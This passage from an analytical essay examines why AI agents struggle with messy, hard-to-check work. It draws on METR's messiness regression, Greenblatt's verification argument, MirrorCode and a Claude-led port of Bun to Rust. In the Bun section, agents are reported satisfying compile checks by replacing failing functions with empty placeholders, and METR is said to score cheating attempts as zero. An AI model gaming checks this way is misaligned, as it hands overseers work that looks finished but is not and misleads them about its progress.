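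Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 for messiness, depending on the details. The sign-ups request's possible scores overlap with that range. Even on the strictest reading, the request ties with the messiest tasks METR measured.

The score also roughly covers the kinds of messiness that recur in the evidence on AI. Context that the worker has to gather corresponds to information seeking, and unstated standards correspond to implicit requirements. The feature on scoring descriptions partly covers ambiguous requests, and the one on real-time coordination partly covers coordination with people. The other 12 points are for different things, so a task could score 8 even if its instructions were perfectly clear and complete. The score also counts each feature once, however much it matters, so a task could score 2 and still be impossible because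 the only person who knows a deciding fact is on holiday.

### Why the slope does not reach the sign-ups request

Suppose the sign-ups request scores 12, the top of its range. That is 8.8 points above METR's average. If the line continued that far, falling 8.1 percentage points for each point of messiness, success would be about 71 percentage points lower than on an average METR task of the same length. An agent with a 50% chance on the average task would then have a −21% chance of fixing sign-ups, which is impossible.

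A straight line was never more than a convenience. Kwa and colleagues describe it as an approximation that gives an intuitive idea of the effect's size. A more plausible rule is that each messy feature divides the odds of success by a fixed amount. A fall from 50% to 41.9% cuts the odds from 1 to about 0.72, which means dividing them by 1.39. If every extra point did the same, 8.8 points would divide the odds by about 18. The two rules agree closely near the middle of METR's data, but not at a score of 12:

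| Success on a task of average messiness | Success at a score of 12, continuing the straight line | Success at a score of 12, dividing the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −21% | 5% |
| 90% | 19% | 34% |
| 99% | 28% | 85% |

The odds version is equivalent to the fixed-penalty view. On a success curve with b of 1.06, dividing the odds by 1.39 for each point of messiness is the same as making the task 36% longer per point. The 8.8 extra points then make the sign-ups request as hard as a task 15 times its length. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would make up that difference in about 14 months.

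Supporters of the barrier view could reply that messy features make each other worse. An agent can cope with vague scoring if it can check its work, and with irreversible mistakes if it knows what to avoid. When it faces vague scoring, no checks and irreversible mistakes together, it may do serious damage before it sees any sign of a problem. Success could then fall much faster above a messiness score of 8 than below it. The decline could also level off, because several features overlap. If an agent already has three reasons why it can't tell how well it is doing, a fourth may make little difference. METR had no task scoring above 8, so we can't tell from its data which of these would happen.

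### Messier tasks are also longer

Kwa and colleagues found that longer tasks tend to be messier and that very few short tasks are very messy. To separate the effect of messiness from that of length, they subtracted the success rate that length predicts from the observed rate, but this correction is only as accurate as the task lengths it uses.

The human times are noisy. In a March 2026 note, METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. For lengths that researchers estimated without a successful human attempt, the factor is 4. This noise can make messiness appear to lower AI success even if it has no effect. Suppose two tasks, one clean and one messy, each have a recorded length of two hours. Since messy tasks usually take longer, the messy one is more likely to be a four-hour task that a fast worker finished in two. AI will do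 worse on it because it is longer, but the difference will show up in the regression as an effect of messiness.

METR also counts only successful attempts when it calculates human times. On longer tasks, people often succeeded less than half the time, and Kwa and colleagues suspected that the recorded lengths of these tasks were too short. If so, the predictions for long, messy tasks were too optimistic, and the messiness penalty looks larger than it is. But according to the note from METR, the longest recorded times in any noisy set are likely to be exaggerated, which would hide part of the penalty.

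METR's success curve leaves out the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Within that range, it will tend to predict too much success on the shortest tasks and too little on the longest. Since the longer tasks are usually messier, this error would also make the penalty for messiness look smaller than it is.

Nobody is sure why AI does worse on long tasks. A researcher who worked on METR's time horizons has proposed five possible reasons, and one is that longer tasks tend to be messier. A one-minute coding job might be a ten-line function with an obvious right answer. An eight-hour job usually requires some taste in design, and a month-long job usually requires talking to whoever asked for it. METR still scores its long tasks automatically, but many involve building elaborate software or improving a series of experiments, where taste matters more.

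The other reasons have little to do with messiness. Long tasks may require specialised knowledge that is hard to look up, although the researcher doubted that this explains much on METR's tasks. They also have more steps, and so more chances for a random slip. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. But a constant error rate can't fully explain the failures, because agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on. Long tasks may also put a model in situations unlike its training, such as working from a record full of its own mistakes, which makes further mistakes more likely. Finally, success on long tasks depends on managing time and computing power well, which models have been poor at.

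If long tasks are hard mainly because they are less well defined, METR's method removes much of the effect of messiness before the regression begins, and the 8.1 points are only the part that length had not already captured. If long tasks are hard mainly because of random slips, subtracting the effect of length is correct. METR's data do not show which explanation is true.

The method is also less useful where the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found this across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On such tasks, a success rate above the length-based prediction would mean little, so researchers could not simply repeat METR's regression on ordinary office work.

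### Features picked with the models of 2025 in mind

Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they thought these affected how well models did, so they describe the list as "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". They warn that the measured penalty may be too large for this reason, and that adjustments based on it will work less well for models released long before or after the current ones.

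Some of the researchers' impressions came from reading records of failed attempts. Agents often assumed they knew how to do something instead of looking it up. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file explaining how to use a programming interface, but agents typically guessed the commands and read the file only after an error. In another, they tried one text encoding after another on a mysterious file, and none ran the standard command that would have identified it. These weaknesses make information seeking a natural choice for the list.

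Such weaknesses can disappear quickly. The researchers sorted 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1, released about a year later. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's. Failures from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it rose from 8 to 16. The newer model was failing at harder tasks, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable, but a list of features based on GPT-4's failures would still have differed from one based on o1's.

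For the messiness analysis, METR tested models from 2023 to 2025. Their average success on HCAST ranged from 23% for the original GPT-4 to 65% for o3, apart from two older models that scored almost nothing. Later models have solved tasks that earlier models failed, including one that requires finding a hidden function with few probes. According to METR's 2026 note, Claude Opus 4.5 never solved this task, and its successor, Opus 4.6, solved it in 83% of attempts. On one RE-Bench problem, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% between the same two models. Both are now well behind the best models.

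Messiness may still matter, since a model can get better at everything and still do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones. But the 8.1-point penalty applies to a particular group of models. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rose about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, and that finding does not depend on the size of the penalty at any one date.

### Scrambled file names

METR also ran a small experiment that avoided the problem of comparing different tasks by making a single task messier. In the original HCAST task, the agent searches a set of nested folders for a fact in a research report. One version asks how many tasks the best-performing agent completed "according to the AR report". Kwa and colleagues replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones such as "final" or "my_file". They also removed the report's name from the question,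 so the agent was told only to find the answer somewhere in the folders.

| Version | Human time | o1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Scrambled names | 53 minutes | 50% |

The change more than doubled the human time, but o1 did better. With the original wording, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to look for, it searched more broadly and found the right document more often.

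The reversal is even larger when measured by excess success. With a horizon of 39 minutes and b of 1.06, o1 has a predicted success rate of 63% on the original 24-minute version and 42% on the scrambled 53-minute version. Its excess success therefore rises by 37 points, from −29 to +8, even though the task had become messier for people.

About a hundred runs across the two versions are too few to show that scrambling helps AI. If half used each version, chance alone would produce a gap of 16 points or more about one time in ten. The human times are also uncertain, since a factor of 2.2 is within the usual spread between individual attempts.

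The supposedly clean version contained a slightly wrong document name. This kind of messiness is ordinary, since colleagues often refer to documents by names that don't match the file names. A person who fails to find the "AR report" will probably notice the ARA report in the same folder. A misleading detail seems to have hurt o1's performance more than a missing one. METR's 16 features barely capture this difference. Both versions require information seeking, and the scrambled one might gain a point for its unusual file names, so the version that o1 found easier would get the same messiness score or a higher one.

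The experiment also shows a limit of measuring messiness by excess success. The regression measures only how much more messiness hurts AI than it hurts people. If a messy feature makes people slower, METR records a longer task and predicts less success for AI. A feature that makes the job harder for people and AI equally therefore has no effect on excess success.

### A 2026 analysis that found almost no pattern

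In 2026 a researcher using METR's data tried to find out which properties of a task make it unusually easy or hard for AI. The researcher used GPT-5.4 rather than human raters to label the tasks. The model explored the files in each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools as an agent attempting it, and rated the task on about 25 yes-or-no features.

Several of these features were nearly the reverse of METR's, such as whether the agent could check its exact score as often as it liked, whether it could recover easily from any mistake, and whether success depended on skill rather than luck. Others had no counterpart in the 2025 list, such as whether the task resembled those AI companies train on, or whether a team could finish it in under a tenth of the time one expert would take. Some features combined several others, including a version of Ryan Greenblatt's category of tasks that are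 easy to check and need no new ideas.

The measure of difficulty was essentially METR's excess success, averaged over two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6). The researcher refined the features and the instructions to GPT-5.4 on a small subset of tasks, and named the three most promising features before analysing the full set. Three statistics then measured how well each feature predicted difficulty:

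- the correlation between the feature and excess success
- the difference in average excess success between tasks with the feature and tasks without it
- how often the feature correctly predicted whether a task was easier or harder than expected, leaving out tasks close to the prediction

The three favoured features had small effects, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. In the wider set, only one feature was statistically significant in the expected direction. That feature was whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and it barely passed, on a single statistic. The test was strict because it corrected for the number of features, but few features passed even without the correction.

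The researcher still believed that AI is much better at some kinds of task than others, and offered several explanations for the null result:

- METR's collection of automatically scored technical tasks may be too narrow, with the biggest differences between kinds of work lying outside it.
- The labels may be poor. Some definitions were vague, yes-or-no answers are crude, and the researcher checked only a limited number of GPT-5.4's ratings. A reference solution might have helped GPT-5.4 judge how much new thinking a task required.
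- The success rates may be misleading. METR gives an attempt zero if the model cheats, even if the model could have solved the task honestly. Some tasks also rely on websites that have changed since people attempted them.
- The predictions may be wrong, because they depend on noisy human times and on an assumed shape for the success curve.
- The real causes may be numerous and tangled together, so that no single feature stands out.

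METR's note gives some idea of how fragile the predictions are. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at very easy tasks, and these failures flattened its fitted curve. The note reports that changing the data to give the model perfect results on everything under 15 minutes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, although the change improved its record. Every measure of excess success for that model depends on which of these curves is right.

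A pattern also had less room to appear in the newer models' results. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours and b of 1.06 has a predicted success rate of about 87% on a two-hour task, so it can beat that prediction by at most about 13 points. The models of 2023 to 2025 had far more room above and below their predicted rates.

Even so, the null result does not contradict METR's slope. METR added up 16 features into one messiness score, while the 2026 analysis mostly tested them one at a time. METR's R² of 0.251 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5 between that score and excess success. If the 16 features were independent, equally common and equally harmful, the correlation for any single one would be −0.5 divided by the square root of 16, or about −0.125. With the 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in METR's revised collection, a correlation has to reach about 0.13 to pass even a lenient significance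 test, so tests of single features could miss a real effect as large as the one METR reported.

The result is evidence against the idea that a single property, such as ease of checking, explains most of the variation in AI success that task length doesn't explain on METR's tasks. An effect that large should have been visible despite the noise, unless GPT-5.4's labels were very bad or the newest models had already overcome the problem. It remains unclear whether the same holds for tasks without automatic scoring.

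The researcher's best guess was that two things explain most of the unevenness. Models do well on tasks close to their training, especially when they know the details of a solution and not just the general approach. They also do well when they can improve a result in small steps, with a score to guide them and little risk of a dead end. Both are related to models' weakness at coming up with new approaches. The guess came from reading records of agents at work, and the statistics did not confirm it. The researcher took the null result as moderate evidence that simple, objective properties of tasks will not describe where AI does well.

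### Later work has not repeated the scoring

Nobody appears to have published messiness scores for newer models using METR's 16 features. METR still regards messiness as a source of uncertainty, but its published horizons don't correct for it. METR's collection has only about 230 tasks, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length can often double or halve a model's estimated horizon, according to METR's note. METR has since added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which its staff found useful, as Newsroom America reported.

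*Messier* (2026) pools 11,891 tasks from 30 agent benchmarks in a common format. It finds that AI agents still succeed much less often at business workflows than at programming, which also improved the most over the period covered. Despite its name, the collection does not rate tasks for messiness, so the gap could equally come from AI companies' heavy training on code. Scoring could also explain part of the gap. Many benchmarks give credit only if a result passes every check, and reported performance changed substantially when *Messier* rescored such tasks to allow partial credit.

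## Is the obstacle messiness, or the lack of a cheap way to check the work?

Programming is tidier than business workflows, and its results are usually quicker to check. A programmer can usually run new code and learn within minutes whether it works, while a manager who changes a pricing policy may have to wait a year. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay on software engineering ("SWE"), *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, argued that ease of checking explains much of what AI does surprisingly well. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, had seen agents make great progress on software projects that would take people months or years. Greenblatt attributed this to the agents being able to test their work and needing few new ideas.

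### How testing stops errors from being fatal

The agent first writes tests for the finished product. It then writes a version of the product and repeatedly runs the tests and fixes whatever fails until the budget runs out. One test for a calendar program might check that February 2028 has 29 days. If the program prints 28, the failed test reveals a bug and gives a good indication of where to look.

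Without tests, even a small error rate at each step ruins a long job. With tests, an error does lasting harm only if the tests miss it. Suppose the agent makes an error on a share e of its steps, the tests catch a share c of these errors, and the agent repairs every error they catch. The chance of finishing n steps with no error left is then

(1 − e(1 − c))^n

For an error rate of 1% and a job of 1,000 steps, this gives:

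| Share of errors the tests catch | Chance of finishing with no error left |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

The agent has an even chance of success at about 0.69/(e(1 − c)) steps. With e = 0.01, that is 69 steps without tests and 6,900 if the tests catch 99% of errors, and the number grows without limit as c approaches 1. Greenblatt similarly argues that an agent that can keep noticing and repairing its mistakes could in principle work on a job of any length, so each doubling of the horizon should eventually become easier than the one before. Greenblatt thought this had already begun on easily checked software tasks.

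The formula favors the agent because it leaves out the new errors that real repairs can cause. The loop also works only if small repairs add up to a finished product, failed tests show what needs fixing, and good tests are fairly easy to write and take few resources to run. The agent may also write bad tests. Greenblatt suggests having several AIs write separate sets of tests, or having the agent improve its tests as it works.

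### Who is able to check

Greenblatt divides tasks into three levels:

1. The agent can check its own work easily and cheaply.
2. A trainer or evaluator can readily check the work, but the agent cannot.
3. The work is hard for anyone to check.

Greenblatt thinks AI performance falls most when the agent can't check its own work, even if an evaluator can still grade the result with a program. The further drop when the evaluator also finds the work hard to grade is much smaller. If this is right, a test with automatic scoring can badly understate how well agents would do on similar work they could check themselves.

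Automatic checks also help during training, because a program can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning without anyone reading the results. The developer can use the same scores to choose between training methods. A trainer can usually run any check that the agent can run, so the same check can help both in training and during the task. Greenblatt had not fully allowed for this. It also makes it hard to tell why a model does well on a task where it can check its own work. The model may have tested its work carefully, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar tasks.

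A task's level can change as models improve. In one small experiment, 12 models released over three years each made three attempts to reproduce a result from a well-known AI safety paper. Almost every attempt failed overall until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. The experimenter argued that the task would have looked impossible to grade automatically in 2023, because the attempts were too far from correct for any check to separate better ones from worse.

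### A precise question can be hard to check

By these definitions, contest mathematics mostly belongs to the middle level. The grader can compare an answer with the key, but a contestant who gets 8 instead of 9 has no such check. Some problems become self-checkable once the solver can run code. In the olympiad problem about 2026, the smaller of the two numbers must lie between 2,027 and 4,052, so a program can try all 2,026 candidates. It finds five pairs, and since x and y are equal in only one of them, there are nine ordered pairs. Other problems concern infinitely many cases, so no search can confirm the answer. A proof can become self-checkable if the solver writes it in Lean, as Alpöge did with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

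Precision and cheap checking can therefore occur separately:

| | The worker can check cheaply | The worker cannot check cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise request** | Rebuild a program so that its output matches the original's | Identify a hidden function with only a few probes |
| **Vague request** | "Make this page load faster" | "Find out why sign-ups fell last month and fix it" |

The request to speed up the page includes no target speed or list of devices, but the worker can measure the effect of each change within seconds.

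Results in mathematics are a problem for a strict version of the checking view, on which agents need feedback while they work. A model can't use FrontierMath's answer key while it is solving the problems. Yet according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier, where Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. Supporters of the checking view can reply that automatic marking still helps in training, that a model can test an idea on small cases, and that a contest solution has fewer steps than a large program and so fewer places to go wrong. Even so, a model can evidently do very well without being able to check its work fully.

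### Twenty times longer, and two or three times shorter

On software tasks that agents can easily check and that need few new ideas, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about 4, and considered well over 100 plausible. For publicly available models at the start of March 2026, that meant a horizon of between a month and several years, if the agent could spend about as much as a person would cost. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's.

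Together these figures imply that horizons on the most checkable software work were 40 to 60 times as long as on typical work at AI companies. At METR's latest doubling time, a factor of 20 equals about 16 months of progress, and a factor of 2 or 3 equals four to six months. If that is right, ordinary messiness shortens AI's horizons much less than easy checking lengthens them. But the factor of 20 also reflects the fact that the checkable work needed no new ideas, and the factor of 2 or 3 is disputed because Naam's later comparison, at 80% success, found a much larger gap.

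The researcher Greenblatt built a system that coordinates many AI agents and gave it two undisclosed software projects. Greenblatt estimates that each might have taken 3 to 30 person-years. Greenblatt reports spending an hour or two writing guidance and later having to remind the agents to keep going, follow the chosen measures of success and clean up their code.

The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result rivalled a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features, and the other seemed likely to end up mostly worse than the best free alternative. By Greenblatt's figures, the agents had done at most a third of the work people would have needed to do for either project. Greenblatt's other evidence included a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself and some results in computer security.

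The estimates are for 50% success. Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon to be closer to hours or days than to months, even at the end of 2026. The 2026 analysis that found almost no pattern in task features doesn't refute the larger claim, because it covered only METR's tasks, which didn't include these projects.

### MirrorCode: rebuilding a program without seeing its code

Greenblatt's evidence included early results from a new test, MirrorCode. In April, Rein (2026) announced in *MirrorCode* that METR had funded the test and developed it with Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced the full version in June. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, agents try to rebuild 25 existing programs, ranging from small utilities to bioinformatics tools and programming language interpreters.

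The agent gets the program's documentation and some sample inputs. It can run the original program as often as it likes but cannot read the source code or go online. If the documentation doesn't explain what happens with an empty file, the agent can run the original on one and see. The original is therefore both an exact specification and a way to check almost any detail.

The agent can score its work against a visible set of tests at any time. Epoch AI adds hidden tests for the final grade, so an agent cannot succeed by storing a table of expected answers. The hidden tests make up 34% of the total on average. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test.

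Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. That is 80 to 680 working hours, or 7 to 57 times the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for the previous model, Opus 4.6. Greenblatt's factor of 20 is within this range, but success on one program does not establish a 50% horizon. The best AI versions of gotree also failed one of the 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking the rebuild was not a success.

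At the launch in June, Opus 4.7 led with a solve rate of 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. All the models could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the largest. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, but a solve requires passing every one. If a program had 2,000 independent tests, an agent would need a 99.965% chance of passing each to have an even chance of passing them all. Epoch AI has since dropped the small programs from its leaderboard and changed the budgets, so newer scores are not comparable with those from June.

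These results help separate length from other kinds of difficulty. Agents could do some jobs that take people weeks, at a time when METR's measured time horizons were still in hours. However, MirrorCode's tasks are both precisely specified and easy to check, so we can't tell which of the two helped. Easy checking was also clearly not enough for the largest programs. The agents could consult the original program whenever they wanted, and one run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

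Memorisation may also have helped, because the models had probably seen the source code of these public programs in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to remember. It concluded that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

The result was very different when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office work. None of them met the organisation's standard for an employee.

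### Moving Bun from one language to another

Bun is a widely used toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, a real job that nobody designed as a test. Bun suffered from crashes and memory leaks, many of them due to mistakes that Rust prevents or cleans up automatically. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

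The job could be checked mainly because Bun already had tests that made more than a million individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust. The software developer Willison (2026) calls this a "crucial enabling factor". The old code also showed what each part of the new code should do, and Rust's compiler found many errors before any test could run.

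Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files. Dozens of copies of Claude then translated all 1,448 files, but none of the resulting code worked. After some reorganisation, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them as a list of jobs. Once the program ran, they worked through the failing tests the same way. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

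At least two other copies of Claude looked for reasons each change was wrong, without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms.

The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

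The tests also missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known bugs that the port introduced, all since fixed. One cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the new limit. Still, Anthropic's own coding tool has run on the new version since June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and so has a stake in how the port is seen.

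The port was messier than a benchmark task because it covered a whole real project and Bun's developers had to be able to maintain the result. Sumner judged maintainability partly by reading the code. But the goal was unusually definite, because the new program had to do what the old one did. Sumner had also settled the biggest design questions in advance by deciding to translate everything at once and keep the new code as close as possible to the old, so a person did the structuring that Simon described. The port is strong evidence that agents can handle a large project when the work is easy to check, but weak evidence that they can handle a vague goal.

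The Ladybird web browser's developers made a similar choice when they also used AI to move code to Rust. In a passage Willison quotes, they say they started with the JavaScript engine because its main parts were fairly self-contained and had extensive tests.

### Large jobs made of small ones

Bun's files averaged about 370 lines, so an agent could translate one without knowing much about the rest. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay argued that jobs like this may not be long tasks in the relevant sense, and proposed measuring a job by the fewest hours each person would need to spend on it if a large supply of people shared the work. To rebuild a program, a newcomer could pick one failing test, run the original to see the right behaviour, repair the copy and leave. By this measure, the agents' horizon on such jobs might be a few days instead of months or years.

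Greenblatt thought that was reasonably likely, but replied that a one-week horizon by the commenter's measure would mean far more than one by METR's, because it might be possible to do many large projects in week-long pieces.

The objection limits what anyone can infer from the Bun port, though it doesn't make the port less useful. Tests catch errors and let a worker who knows little about a project change it safely. Both advantages shrink when a project's parts depend heavily on each other. Greenblatt's own examples of software that is harder to build in small steps are systems that run on many machines at once and programs that depend on sophisticated algorithms. A month spent designing such software is therefore not equivalent to a month spent repairing failed tests.

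### Poor judgment and missing ideas

Agents also show poor judgment on fully specified work. In Greenblatt's software projects, they chose bad priorities, wrote low-quality code and tended to stop before trying the harder improvements. On smaller research projects, their main problem was making poor choices or thinking something was good when it wasn't. Similarly, METR's staff found no use for the evaluations models had designed. Greenblatt thinks judgment is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities, which would widen the gap between clean and messy work.

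Models' scores can drop a lot when graders also assess judgment. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of that benchmark's programming tasks before grading included taste and design, and 15.9% after. Fable 5's score fell less, from 46.5% to 29.1%, which put it ahead of GPT-5.5. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) also reports that models struggle to respect unstated constraints, which is one reason reviewers reject code that passes its tests.

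A supporter of the checking view could answer that agents have poor taste because no easy test measures it. That may be true, but if every failure counts as a failure of checking, no result could count against the view. A fair test needs tasks that someone has classified as easy or hard to check before seeing how AI does on them. MirrorCode's largest programs come close to this, since easy checks were part of the design, and all the models tested in June failed on those programs.

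Other tasks are easy to check but need new ideas. Greenblatt asked agents to improve something in AI research that was already well optimised, where they could measure any gain. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week, compared with months on the software projects. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them. An agent can learn from a failed test that its latest attempt is no better than the last one, but it still has to think of a better idea.

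This limit may already be weakening. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude very probably needed new ideas. But mathematics may be a favourable case, because few office jobs have a check as complete as Lean.

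## Missing context and incomplete requests

A failed test can show an agent that its code is wrong, but tests can't supply a fact that only a colleague knows or settle what a manager meant by "fix it". The sign-ups request omits a fact and also leaves the manager's meaning unclear. With the right records, an agent could find out when a feature was switched off, but if the manager has never said which kind of sign-up matters, the agent has to ask or guess.

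### Six small jobs in METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues illustrate the value of context with a maintainer repairing a software package. The maintainer may guess the cause from earlier bugs, find the faulty lines quickly, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. An outsider could learn a lot about the bugs and the code by reading, but the organisation's priorities are harder to learn because they may not be written down.

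Kwa and colleagues based their comparison of contractors and maintainers on five recent issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. An issue is a short written bug report or request for a change. One issue described two unrelated pieces of work, so the researchers split it, making six tasks. Maintainers had done the work as part of their jobs. Outside contractors attempted four of the tasks, and three AI models from 2024 made at least five attempts at each of the six.

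Maintainers then graded the results by hand, as they would review a colleague's work. A solution scored 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only small blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | Extra time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a step that stops with a "no such file" error | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 76 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
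| Second half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 64 min | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 88 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct a statistical resampling method | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 93 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models scored zero on the remaining two tasks, which took maintainers 20 minutes and almost four hours.

METR's success curve gives very different predictions depending on whose time counts as the length of a task. For o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and b of 1.06, the curve predicts an average success rate of 84% on the four tasks in the table using the maintainers' times and 30% using the contractors' times. The model's average score was 0.43, closer to the contractors' figure. The match is loose because scores with partial credit are not quite success rates, and o1 did very well on two tasks and failed completely on the other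 two.

The contractors and the models also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often did not know the tools, and one question was what DVC (a program the code relied on) was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. Similar results on four tasks therefore don't show that the same thing holds back models and newcomers, or that the same help would benefit both.

Familiarity made reviewing easier too. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade an attempt, against 8 minutes for contractors, and agreed with each other much more closely than contractors did. Review time affects whether an agent saves anybody time. Suppose reviewing an attempt takes r minutes, the maintainer could do the job alone in m minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the maintainer does the work after a failure, the expected time is r + (1 − p)m, which is less than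 m only if p is greater than r/m. With r at 3.5 minutes, the agent needs a success rate above 70% to save time on a five-minute job, but only about 18% on a 20-minute job. The 70% is probably too high, because the easiest jobs were generally quicker to review than average. Even so, an agent can be as good as a capable stranger and still be of little use to the person who knows the code best.

### An eight-hour horizon in a newcomer's hours

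This is why METR compares its time horizons to a new hire's work, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work.

Converting a newcomer's hours into an experienced employee's requires knowing how familiarity saves time. If it makes people 5 to 18 times faster, as the ratios in METR's study suggest, an eight-hour horizon corresponds to 27 to 96 minutes of an experienced employee's work. But missing context may have added about 80 minutes to each job instead of multiplying its length. In the table, the contractors needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers on every task, even though one task took the maintainer four times as long as the others.

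| Horizon in a newcomer's time | Experienced employee's time, if familiarity makes people 10 times faster | Experienced employee's time, if familiarity saves 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 48 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 40 hours | 4 hours | 38 hours 40 minutes |

A second small comparison also fits the idea that being new to the code adds a fixed amount of time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from public Python projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors who were new to the code try six of them. Four issues estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two estimated at one to four hours each took between two and three hours, so being new added little or no time on the longer jobs.

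If missing context adds a fixed amount of time, the fixed-penalty view is too pessimistic, because the ratio between the two horizons shrinks as they grow. Measured growth would also depend on whose task times researchers use. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days with the SWE-bench estimates, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the SWE-bench estimates were too short for the easiest issues, at least by a contractor's standards.

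A handful of jobs is too few to show that missing context always adds the same amount of time, and it certainly doesn't add 80 minutes everywhere. Kwa and colleagues cite a range of a few weeks to more than a year for onboarding, when a new employee learns the job. Someone who has served the same client for ten years may know which promises a predecessor made and which subjects to avoid. If a newcomer would need three months to learn all this, an agent with a 40-hour horizon falls far short of being able to learn it, even if every relevant email is on file. If the knowledge exists only in somebody's memory, a longer horizon won't help unless the agent can get that person to share it.

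An employee also does most of the learning only once. A contractor who took on all four of METR's issues would have learned what DVC was on the first, but an agent that starts each job without notes from the last one has to learn it again. Good notes should therefore help an agent a lot, if it uses them.

### The same issue with less detail

It is hard to separate the effect of missing information from other sources of difficulty when comparing different tasks. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by changing only the wording of each task. They started from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had judged clear enough to solve, and had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each. The vaguer versions kept the specific terminology but dropped most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. The codebase and the grading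 tests stayed the same.

Each model worked under three conditions:

- **Full detail:** the agent got the original issue and could not ask questions.
- **Short version:** the agent got the vaguer issue and could not ask questions.
- **Short version with questions:** the agent got the vaguer issue and had to question a simulated user.

GPT-4o played the user. It had the original issue and a list of the files that needed changing, and if a question went beyond these, it replied that it did not have the information. This setup is simpler than that of some workplace tests with simulated colleagues, because there was only one user to ask, who always replied.

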